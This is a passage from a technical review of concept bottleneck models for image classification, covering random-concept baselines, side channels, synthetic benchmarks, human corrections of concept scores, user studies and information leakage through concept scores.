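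A sparse read-out makes this harder, as Srivastava and colleagues found with their layer of untrained random units. For ImageNet, they used 4,096 units on ResNet-50 features. With five weights per class, the random layer reached 41.5%, compared with 60.3% for the label-free model and 73.2% for their own VLG-CBM. Averaged over settings from 5 to 30 weights per class, the random layer reached 62.0%, only 6 points below the label-free model. On the birds, whose species the backbone had already learned, the random layer averaged 73.4%, compared with 69.1% for the label-free model.

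These units had no names. De Santis and colleagues ran the test with random words instead, putting them through VLG-CBM's full training procedure on the birds. The model came close to black-box accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision. This happened because, when the procedure labels images, its object detector searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for that photograph's class. A random word assigned to the crow can therefore count as present only in photographs of crows, and learning that "concept" is almost the same as learning to recognise crows.

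VLG-CBM's published accuracy of 75.8% on the birds with five concepts is therefore not good evidence for its concepts. In the modified version in the table above, the detector searches every photograph for every concept. Accuracy fell with both real and random words, and the real words did only slightly better. The ImageNet cells for this version are empty because running it would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

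M-CBM beat its own random-word version when it used three to five concepts per decision. From about ten concepts upwards, the two were similar. Its 73.7% accuracy at five concepts is therefore better evidence of the quality of its concepts than its average over the larger settings is.

### Side channels

When the concept list is incomplete, an engineer can recover the lost accuracy with a side channel. Many papers call it a residual connection because it supplies information missing from the concepts. It can be a few unnamed units beside the concept layer or a separate network whose output is added to the class score. The vectors in concept embedding models also act as a side channel, since they carry information that the concept probabilities do not.

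In the bird experiments in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), a concept embedding model was 81.8% accurate and a black box 81.7%, so the side channel eliminated the loss of accuracy. Related models with a more readable final step were less accurate. LICEM, which makes that step linear, reached 70.4%, and a model that builds a logical rule for each image reached 19.8%.

The drawback of concept embedding models is that their concept scores do not fully account for their answers. Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of a trained model's accuracy the scores could explain by fitting a linear classifier to them. The model identified the bird species correctly 76.9% of the time, and the classifier did so 69.7% of the time. When the researchers trained on the labels for individual photographs, the gap grew from 7 to 15 percentage points. In both cases, a classifier that used the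 model's concept vectors instead of the scores recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the missing information was in the vectors.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure this dependence without fitting a new classifier. They run the model twice on each image. The first run is normal, and in the second the side channel gets a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training set. The sidechannel independence score is the share of images for which both runs give the same answer:

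SIS = (1/N) Σ_n 1[y_n = ȳ_n]

Here y_n is the normal answer for image n, and ȳ_n is the answer without the side channel's information. A score of 1 means the side channel never changes an answer. On a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, even two unrelated sets of answers would agree about half the time, so a score of 0.5 is already very low. The estimate is also less precise than the paper reports. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, the paper gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but its formula gives about 56% to 64%.

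Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient, which was adding two handwritten digits with the digits themselves as the concepts. The usual training objective doesn't discourage a model from using the side channel when the concepts are sufficient.

Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty for differences between the model's answers with and without the side channel. On celebrity photographs, a model with a linear read-out reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the large weights for the answer "young" belonged to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of the largest had belonged to unnamed units without it. On this task, then, most of the side channel's influence was unnecessary.

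The penalty worked less well when the read-out was too simple for the task. A linear read-out can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present", even from perfect scores. A side channel can solve the problem by carrying two extra, unnamed units, one for "the first without the second" and one for "the second without the first", which the read-out adds up. On the digit task, models with linear read-outs were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. A neural network read-out could stay accurate without the side channel, but it is harder to interpret.

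### Tests where the right concepts are known

On real photographs, nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of a missing concept or a wrong score. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets and set the rule themselves.

One dataset has pictures of two types of fictional robot, "Glorps" and "Drents". Each robot has nine body parts, each with two possible values, such as a round or square head. A known formula uses some of these values to compute the probability of each type. Feet are either pointy or flat, and come in ten finer shapes. The training images show only six of these shapes, while the test images show all ten.

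The researchers then compared two concept lists. The "oracle" list contains the seven concepts the formula uses. The "discovered" list is what a person might write down after looking at the training images, so it names the six visible foot shapes instead of "pointy". They also measured accuracy after replacing every predicted concept with its true value, which removes errors in the scores so that only the list and the read-out affect the result.

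| Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 88% | |
| Bottleneck, oracle list | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Bottleneck, discovered list | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the right list, the bottleneck was less accurate than the black box only because some concept scores were wrong, especially those for whether a robot has knees. The model detected knees no better than by guessing. With the discovered list, the model was less accurate than the black box even when every score was perfect. In the test set, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was missing from the list, so all their foot concepts were marked "absent" and the read-out couldn't tell pointy feet from flat ones. It was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

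A concept embedding model, which adds a side channel, reached 85.8% accuracy with the discovered list and no corrections, 8 points above the plain bottleneck but still below the black box. Its vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a read-out trained on the familiar robots could not reliably use. A probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet read the shape with 99% accuracy, while probes trained on the familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%.

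Training on concept labels can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is poor. Another tested design uses one shared encoding of the image to predict both the concepts and the answer. With the discovered list, it became 8 points more accurate when the researchers removed the concept terms from its training loss, because learning the wrong distinctions between feet had made the encoding less useful. Automatically generated concepts didn't solve the problem either. The label-free method reached only 72% to 74% with three different automatic lists or labellings.

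The other dataset, 1,000 pictures of completed Sudoku boards, suits a bottleneck much better. Half the boards are valid, and some digits are printed while others are handwritten. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Each model may decline to answer when its confidence is low, but it has to be right on 99% of the boards it answers. The measure is coverage, the share of boards it answers under that condition.

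The plain bottleneck model had a coverage of 79.8%, compared with 2.6% for the black box. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck splits the problem into two easier ones, checking each row, column or block and then combining the results, while the black box has to learn the whole rule at once. The black box would probably do better with more data, since a thousand boards with one label each is very little for learning that rule. This fits the knee results, where concept labels were most useful as a substitute for extra images.

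Small errors in the concept scores add up on this task, because one wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid. If each of the 27 concepts had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 24% of boards would contain at least one error, and at 3% the share would be 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar rise when they reduced the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell. Each concept became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half, and the bottleneck model's coverage fell to 58.8%. The black box still answered only 4.3% of the boards.

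## Can a person correct the model by editing its concepts?

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with a new value, and the read-out recomputes the answer. For example, the radiologist can lower the score for a bone spur that isn't there. She can also explore hypothetical cases, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were normal.

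An intervention changes a concept score in the model, not the patient's knee. If a radiologist lowers the spur score and the predicted grade falls from 3 to 1, she learns how the model uses that score, but not whether removing the spur would help the patient, because a model can rely on findings that accompany a disease without causing it.

### Overwriting a score

The value that replaces a predicted concept depends on what the concept layer passes to the read-out. In the knee model, Koh and colleagues replace the predicted severity of a finding with the recorded severity. If the layer passes probabilities, the user enters 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.

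No finite logit represents certainty, so Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of a unit's logits on the training images for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". If 95% of the training images have a logit below 3 for "black wing", a user who marks the wing as black sets the logit to 3.

This can push the score the wrong way because, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out, the model's own logit may already be more extreme than the percentile. If the logit was 4, confirming that the wing is black lowers it to 3. The 95th percentile may also be a weak signal of "present" for rare concepts. Some bird attributes apply to only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs, so the 95th percentile lies near the boundary between birds that have the attribute and birds that lack it.

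Many of the 112 bird concepts also describe the same property, such as a red wing and a black wing. Koh and colleagues assume that a person who looks at the wing can give its colour in one answer, so they overwrite all the wing-colour concepts together. They skip any part of the bird that isn't visible in the photograph.

### Corrections copied from the labels

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by copying the true value of each concept from the dataset, so no radiologist took part in their tests. On the knee x-rays, they corrected the findings in a fixed order, which they chose using held-out x-rays and applied to every patient. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the root-mean-square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

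Independent training had slightly higher error than the other schemes before any correction, but the lowest once all ten findings were correct. Only its read-out was trained on true findings, so the corrected values resembled its training inputs. Corrections improved every model except the jointly trained one whose λ was too small.

A linear read-out gained less from corrections than the three-layer network did, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The grade may depend on combinations of findings, which a linear read-out can't use however accurate the findings are. Before correction, errors in the predicted scores might hide that disadvantage.

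The knee result is promising because most of the copied values came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues say it hints that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, and that only human studies could establish this. But radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the copied values already contain part of the answer.

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that correcting every concept reduced the species error on the bird dataset to 0%. A majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept values, so a full set of true values identifies the species. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs labelled with clinical findings, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every concept was corrected.

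A real user would set the concepts to match the bird in the picture, which can make the species prediction worse. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for these few, an intervention reduced the error only if it incorrectly set the underparts to black. They also tested the common practice of marking a concept as absent when the body part is out of view. This raised the species error more than sevenfold on photographs whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly.

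Recent papers still use the true labels in this way. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept that the labels mark as present, which raised accuracy on the birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 61% of the errors (roughly 830 photographs) but made 10% of the correct answers wrong (roughly 440). Cagliyan and colleagues go further in what they call human intervention. They insert the top concept of the true class into the caption, which requires already knowing the class. This raises accuracy on the most error-prone classes by 12 to 14 percentage points.

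### Which concept to ask about

An expert may not have time to check every concept score, so Shin and colleagues compared several rules for ranking which of an image's concepts to check first. In the table, p is the predicted probability of a concept, y is the current set of class probabilities, and y₁ and y₀ are the class probabilities after setting the concept to present or absent. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty.

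| Rule | Check the concept with the highest |
|---|---|
| Uncertain concept | 1 / \|p − 0.5\| |
| Contribution | sum over classes of \|p × slope of the class score in p\| |
| Expected change | (1 − p) KL(y₀, y) + p KL(y₁, y) |
| Expected gain in certainty | H(y) − (1 − p) H(y₀) − p H(y₁) |

The rules can disagree. Suppose a model gives the first of two species a probability of 0.7. It gives the leg colour a probability of 0.5, the most uncertain value, and a crest a probability of 0.8. The leg colour has no weight for either species, but confirming the crest would raise the first species to 0.8, and ruling it out would lower it to 0.2. The uncertainty rule picks the leg colour, although the answer can't change the prediction. The expected-change rule scores the leg colour at 0 and the crest at 0.2 × 0.534 + 0.8 × 0.026 = 0.13, so it picks the crest. This rule has to run the read-out 2k +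 2 times, or 226 times for the birds, but saving an expert's attention matters more than saving that computation.

On the bird images, the simple uncertainty rule halved the species error with 12 corrected concepts, while random selection needed 43. The advantage was smaller when one answer corrected a whole group of concepts, which is closer to how a person would work. In that setting, the rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and random selection needed 11. On SkinCon, expected change did best, but its lead over random selection was also smaller. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images was more effective than giving every image the same number, since easy images need few.

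Having a person check more concepts does not always increase the net benefit. In the Sudoku test of Skirzyński and colleagues, a person verifies rows, columns or blocks only on boards that the model declines to classify. The net benefit is the share of boards classified minus the average share of concepts checked. At high resolution, it was 79.8% for the plain bottleneck model without help, 81.9% with up to three checks per declined board, and 74.5% with all 27. Many invalid boards that broke only a few rules remained undecided even after a person had verified all 27 concepts.

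### Letting one correction update the others

In a stochastic model, correcting a bird's main colour also shifts the score for a yellow crown, by an amount that depends on how far the corrected logit moves. If the correction sets the logit to a percentile that moves it in the wrong direction, related concepts would shift the wrong way too.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the new logit within a confidence region around the predicted one. The logit must move towards the corrected value, but only as far as is plausible given the model's uncertainty. For a single logit with a variance of 1 and a 99% region, the largest move is 2.58. The read-out still receives an exact 0 or 1 for the corrected concept, and the chosen logit only determines how the other concepts shift.

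To measure the benefit on the birds, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of corrections and took the area under the curve, scaled to a maximum of 1. Adding correlations to a finished model raised the area from 0.955 to 0.968, and including corrections in the training raised it to 0.970. The differences are small partly because every curve approaches perfect accuracy once true labels replace all the predicted concepts. The start of the curve matters more to someone who makes only a few corrections, and there the fully retrained stochastic model did better than the add-on trained without corrections.

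### When the correction is wrong

All these gains assume that the person is right. Skirzyński and colleagues dropped that assumption in their test with fictional robots. They compared perfect corrections with those from a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and with those from a language model that looks at the picture. The table shows the accuracy of a plain bottleneck model that has the right list of concepts. Without corrections, this model reached 84.5%, compared with 88% for the black box.

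| Corrections from | Up to one | Up to three | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

After the fallible expert answered one well-chosen question, the bottleneck model performed as well as the black box, but further questions undid part of the gain. Presumably the model was already right more than 80% of the time about many of the remaining concepts, so the expert introduced more errors than she removed.

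The language model was also correct about 80% of the time, but it did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees. That concept needed correcting most often, because the bottleneck model also predicted it no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, their gains swapped too. Correctors help to the extent that they are right where the model is wrong, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

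An engineer might respond by removing a concept that the model can't detect. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this by forcing the weight for knees to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, because the model no longer used the concept whose correction would have helped most.

With automatic concepts, even true corrections lowered accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, the accuracy of a label-free model trained on CLIP's labels fell from 71.9% to 60.8% after up to one correction, and to 53.6% after all of them. To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1. No concept switched between present and absent, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The read-out had relied on the exact decimal values, which any intervention erases. Accuracy dropped in the same way on two real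 datasets.

A model can also learn when to hand a concept to a person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept predictor an extra output for doing this. In the ideal version of the loss, a wrong prediction by the model adds 1. Handing the concept over adds a fixed penalty, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The best policy is therefore to hand it over when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's chance of error plus the penalty. If the model has a 30% chance of error and the person has a 20% chance, this is worthwhile with a penalty of 0.05 but not 0.15.

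Pugnana and colleagues tested a model that could defer concepts to simulated people, whose mistakes were based on how unsure the original labellers said they were. Over the whole bird dataset, this model was no better at naming species than one that could defer only the final answer. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, though, the model deferred only five of the 112 concepts, and the simulated person's answers led to the right species even though some were wrong.

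### Images unlike the training data

Corrections would be most valuable on images that confuse the model but not the person, such as grainy x-rays. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding specks of noise to test images and then supplying true concept values. The plain bottleneck model eventually reached the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones. Each correction replaces the model's score for a concept with a constant, so once every concept has its true value, the noise no longer affects the answer.

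Concept embedding models did not recover in this way. The network computes their concept vectors from the noisy image, so the noise still affects them after every correction. The vectors do help on clean images, where the concept embedding model was 74.4% accurate with only a quarter of the bird attributes, compared with 56.5% for the plain model. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* describes the same weakness in models with side channels and reports that restricting the read-out to a few fixed formulas reduces it.

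Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM. It builds the vector for "present" from a fixed part u⁺, which is the same for all images, and a part r⁺ that depends on the image x:

v⁺ = u⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be uncertain on noisy images, so the model keeps less of the image-dependent part for them. On noisy pictures of animals, with a tenth of the attributes, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than a concept embedding model's. The method still needs someone who can recognise the concept through the noise, but in this test the corrections came from the labels.

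### What people achieve

Studies with real users have found much smaller gains. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with dermatological expertise to diagnose ten skin images with a model's help. The doctors could move a slider for each of 22 findings. Seven doctors made 93 edits, of which 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The doctors who made edits were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, but the group was too small to tell this difference from chance. The edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the findings, yet the model's diagnoses were no more accurate afterwards, apparently because it did not weigh the findings as the doctors did.

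Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Players made better choices when they saw the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, than when they saw only the suggestion. Editing the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further, but it was associated with more agreement with the model (87% compared with 77%). The researchers suspect that some of this extra trust was misplaced.

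Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test, with 363 people judging whether emails were fraudulent and 342 telling two species of sparrow apart. For each task, they trained a bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each participant judged ten items without feedback. In both tasks, the model classified eight of the ten items correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to see the model's answer, to see its answer and concepts, or to see and edit the concepts.

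| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and no kind was significantly better than another. Concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who could see but not edit the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. On the sparrows, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while the answer-only group did not. The differences among the three supported groups were again not significant.

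People were more likely to edit a concept that the model had detected wrongly than one it had detected correctly. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow judgements were right 88% of the time when they involved an edit and 79% of the time when they did not. Email judgements showed no such difference.

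About a third of the people who could edit never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. This comparison is weaker than the others because it undoes the random assignment, and people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. They attribute the rise mainly to people resisting the model's mistakes better, since accuracy on the images the model got wrong went from 60% to 65%. But accuracy on the images it got right also rose, from 89% to 91%, and there were four times as many of them, so they probably contributed at least as much.

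The ability to edit had little effect on how people felt about the model. In the sparrow task, those who could edit were more confident in their decisions than those working alone. In both tasks, people who actually edited were less likely than the answer-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice, although overall trust did not differ significantly. Their doubt may be a reasonable response to seeing the system's mistakes.

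Simulations score the model's answer after a correction, while Bogani and colleagues score the person's final decision. Someone who notices that the model has missed a striped chest can overrule its answer without editing the concept. That may be why showing the concepts helped about as much as making them editable. It also makes a steep rise in simulated accuracy poor evidence that people will make better decisions. The simulated expert with 80% accuracy, who raised the robot model's accuracy by 4 points with one correction, is probably a better guide than the perfect one.

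Even the results with human participants come from favourable conditions. Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. They did not vary how accurately the model detected concepts, and both tasks had only two possible answers. With more classes, people may need the model's help more, but the model would usually need more concepts too, which would give people more scores to check.

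## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A user who corrects the score for "striped chest" assumes that it represents only a striped chest. That assumption fails when the score also carries other information about the class, which is called leakage. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs using a single concept, "is female". Half the animals of each kind are female and the photographs don't show which, so the right score is 0.5 for every animal. If the network instead gives every cat 0.51 and every dog 0.49, both scores still round to 0.5. But a read-out that multiplies the score by 200 and subtracts 100 gets 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and the sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for "cat".

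Joint training rewards this small shift because it lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.13 while raising the average concept loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. Concept accuracy stays at 50%, so comparing the scores with the labels would not reveal the shift. Havasi and colleagues describe a version with two concepts that cats and dogs share. The network scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the read-out compares the two scores. In an example from Debole and colleagues, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

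Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. A model leaks if

I(Ĉ; X | C) > 0

which means that even when the true concepts C are known, the scores Ĉ still carry information about the input X. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. In the example, an animal's sex carries no information about whether it is a cat or a dog, while the score carries all of it.

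### Concepts that predict too well

The first experiments on leakage date from 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) trained knee models with only one of the ten findings in the concept layer. It compared each model with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the radiologists' recorded value for that finding. The oracle's root-mean-square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across findings. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. Because the single concept unit in these models predicted the grade much better than the true value of its concept did, it must carry other information.

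Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential training avoids the problem because the grade does not influence the concept layer. Their figures fit this only roughly. The sequential models did at least as well as the oracle on every finding, and on one their error was 0.09 lower.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every image. A model given the true concept values could only guess, and would be right 50% of the time, but this model was right 69% of the time.

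The predicted probability that an image shows a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. The scores for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Meaningless concepts leak information in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated each as a concept that is true on one side and false on the other. The table shows the accuracy on another odd-or-even task, where a network working directly from the pixels reached 99%.

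| Random concepts | From their true 0/1 values | From predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The probabilities always did better, and their lead grew with the number of concepts. The middle column shows that even exact yes-or-no values of meaningless concepts can carry a lot of information about the image. This is related to the way random words can work as concepts for photographs.

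Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another of their tests, the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the model has concepts for only the first two. Those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, so a model that used only the true values of the two concepts could be right at most 75% of the time. A jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two concept units also predicted the sign of the third number with an ROC-AUC of about 0.75, although that number is independent of both concepts.

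Mahinpei and colleagues tried to solve this by adding a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it. Its ROC-AUC for the third number averaged 0.4 and varied by 0.4 between runs. The two named units still carried some of the information about that number.

### Saliency maps of wings and legs

Leakage experiments test what information a score contains, while a saliency map is used to find which parts of the picture affect the score. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient, which is how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as random noise, to the real photograph.

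Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for bird concepts, using photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, not just the wing. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. Joint and independent models gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

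The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The published maps cover only a few photographs, and the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept layers. A map also shows only which parts of an image a score is sensitive to, not which property of those parts matters. If the map for "wing pattern" had covered only the wing, the unit might still have been using the wing to recognise the species. A map that covers the whole bird could mean that the unit relies on the whole bird or that the method is noisy.

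It is still plausible that the network really relies on the whole bird, because the shared labels make the species a good guide to the wing pattern. The patch experiments by Saralajew and colleagues are firmer evidence of this, because a network can't use pixels it doesn't receive.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used integrated gradients to measure how much each concept mattered to the predicted species, and compared the results with those for the concept oracle. Agreement (R²) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. The joint model seems to use its concepts differently from how the oracle uses the true attributes. Some disagreement would arise anyway, because many bird attributes overlap, so different weights can give the same predictions.

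### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. When a user overwrites a unit for wing colour, any other information in it is lost too, so the model's prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the wing.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the loss term described earlier, which pulls each unit towards a fixed target:

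L = L_task + β Σ_j L_concept,j + γ Σ_j ½ (z_j − m_j)²

Here z_j is the value of unit j before noise, and m_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The term comes from an upper bound on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information the unit carries about the image beyond its concept. The weight γ sets how strongly training removes that information.

The method needs the random noise it adds to each unit, which has a standard deviation of 1, because a read-out could otherwise amplify the difference between 3.0 and 3.2, just as it amplified the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 for the cats and dogs. The noise mostly hides that difference. The fixed targets also make corrections simpler, because a user who marks a concept as present can set its unit to 3 instead of a percentile from the training data.

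To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues leave some labelled properties out of the concept list and check whether the units contain them anyway. For a withheld property N, they train one small network to predict N from the true concepts C and another to predict it from the true concepts and the unit values Z together. The losses of the two networks estimate how uncertain N remains in each case, written H(N | C) and H(N | C, Z). The uncertainty reduction ratio is

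URR = [H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

For example, a beak that is equally likely to be black or yellow has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the true concepts reduce this to 0.8 bits and adding the units reduces it to 0.5, the URR is 30%.

The table gives results for Shapes3d, the computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and for the birds. For Shapes3d, the task is to name an object's shape, the concepts are its colour and size, and the withheld properties are the colours of the floor and wall. For the birds, the concepts come from 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes, and the other groups are withheld.

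| Model | Shapes3d: URR | Shapes3d: task accuracy | Birds: URR | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

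An object's colour and size reveal almost nothing about its shape, so the Shapes3d concepts alone can support an accuracy of only about 30%. The rest of the ordinary bottleneck model's perfect score comes from leakage. Information also leaks when it doesn't help with the task. The ordinary model's units removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which is of no use for naming the shape, while the minimal models removed none.

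The model with low γ has a URR of only 2.5% but still identifies every shape correctly, so its units must contain the shape. The URR doesn't reflect this because it tests only for the colours of the floor and wall. A low URR therefore shows that the units lack the properties someone thought to withhold, but other information may still leak.

The method has much less effect on photographs. On the birds, the largest reduction in URR is 1.4 percentage points, with a spread of about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, the URR falls only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy on the birds falls only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% at the highest γ.

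### Measures that need no withheld properties

In practice, nobody has labels for the properties missing from a concept list, so other measures compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. Debole and colleagues rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer and check whether the predicted values give better answers than the true values do. Skirzyński and colleagues calculate concept-task leakage, how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does, averaged over the concepts. On their robot pictures, with the discovered list of concepts, leakage was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model.

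An energy-based model, which measures how well images, concepts and classes fit together, scored only 0.002 for concept-task leakage. But Skirzyński and colleagues explain that this model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so it gains little from encoding extra information in them. In the Shapes3d test, the same type of model had a URR of 47%, slightly higher than the black box's. Someone who chose a model by concept-task leakage alone might pick the one whose concepts matter least to its answers.

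The estimates also depend on the tool that produces them, because exact mutual information is rarely computable. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* found that the stability of its measure depended on the classifier, and that XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. The study used mainly artificial data.

### Hard concepts and their price

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before the read-out removes the decimals, which can carry hidden information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A model with soft scores was still highly accurate, while one with rounded scores fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

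Rounding alone is not always enough, however. Scores of 0.51 for cats and 0.49 for dogs would become 1 and 0, and the read-out could still tell the two animals apart. Havasi and colleagues therefore also train the read-out on true concepts, so it never learns to use such a code.

Hard concepts reduce accuracy partly because the model predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Separate draws would produce an animal with both or neither half the time, and the read-out was never trained on such an animal. Predicting the concepts one after another, as Havasi and colleagues do, avoids these combinations but is much slower.

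For concepts missing from the list, they add a side channel of unnamed 0/1 concepts. When an answer has to rest on the named concepts alone, a small extra network estimates the unnamed ones from the named ones, which cuts the side channel off from the image. The same network helps to estimate how complete the list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

If the image and the concepts together provide 2 bits of information about the answer and the concepts alone provide 1.5, the completeness is 0.75. A low value means a model without leakage or a side channel will lose accuracy.

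### A penalty on all information from the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual architectures and adds a penalty on I(X; C), where C now stands for the predicted concepts. Unlike the minimal model's penalty, this one also applies to information about the concepts themselves, so the method relies on the concept and task losses to preserve the information it needs.

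They measured leakage with the oracle impurity score, which compares how well a concept's unit predicts the other concepts with how well its true value does. For a jointly trained bird model with soft scores, one version of the penalty lowered this score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6%, compared with 91.9% for their black-box model. When they removed the most predictive half of the concepts, which is when leakage can help a model most, the penalty lowered the score only from 16.3 to 13.2. On the animal dataset, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points and sometimes lowered it.

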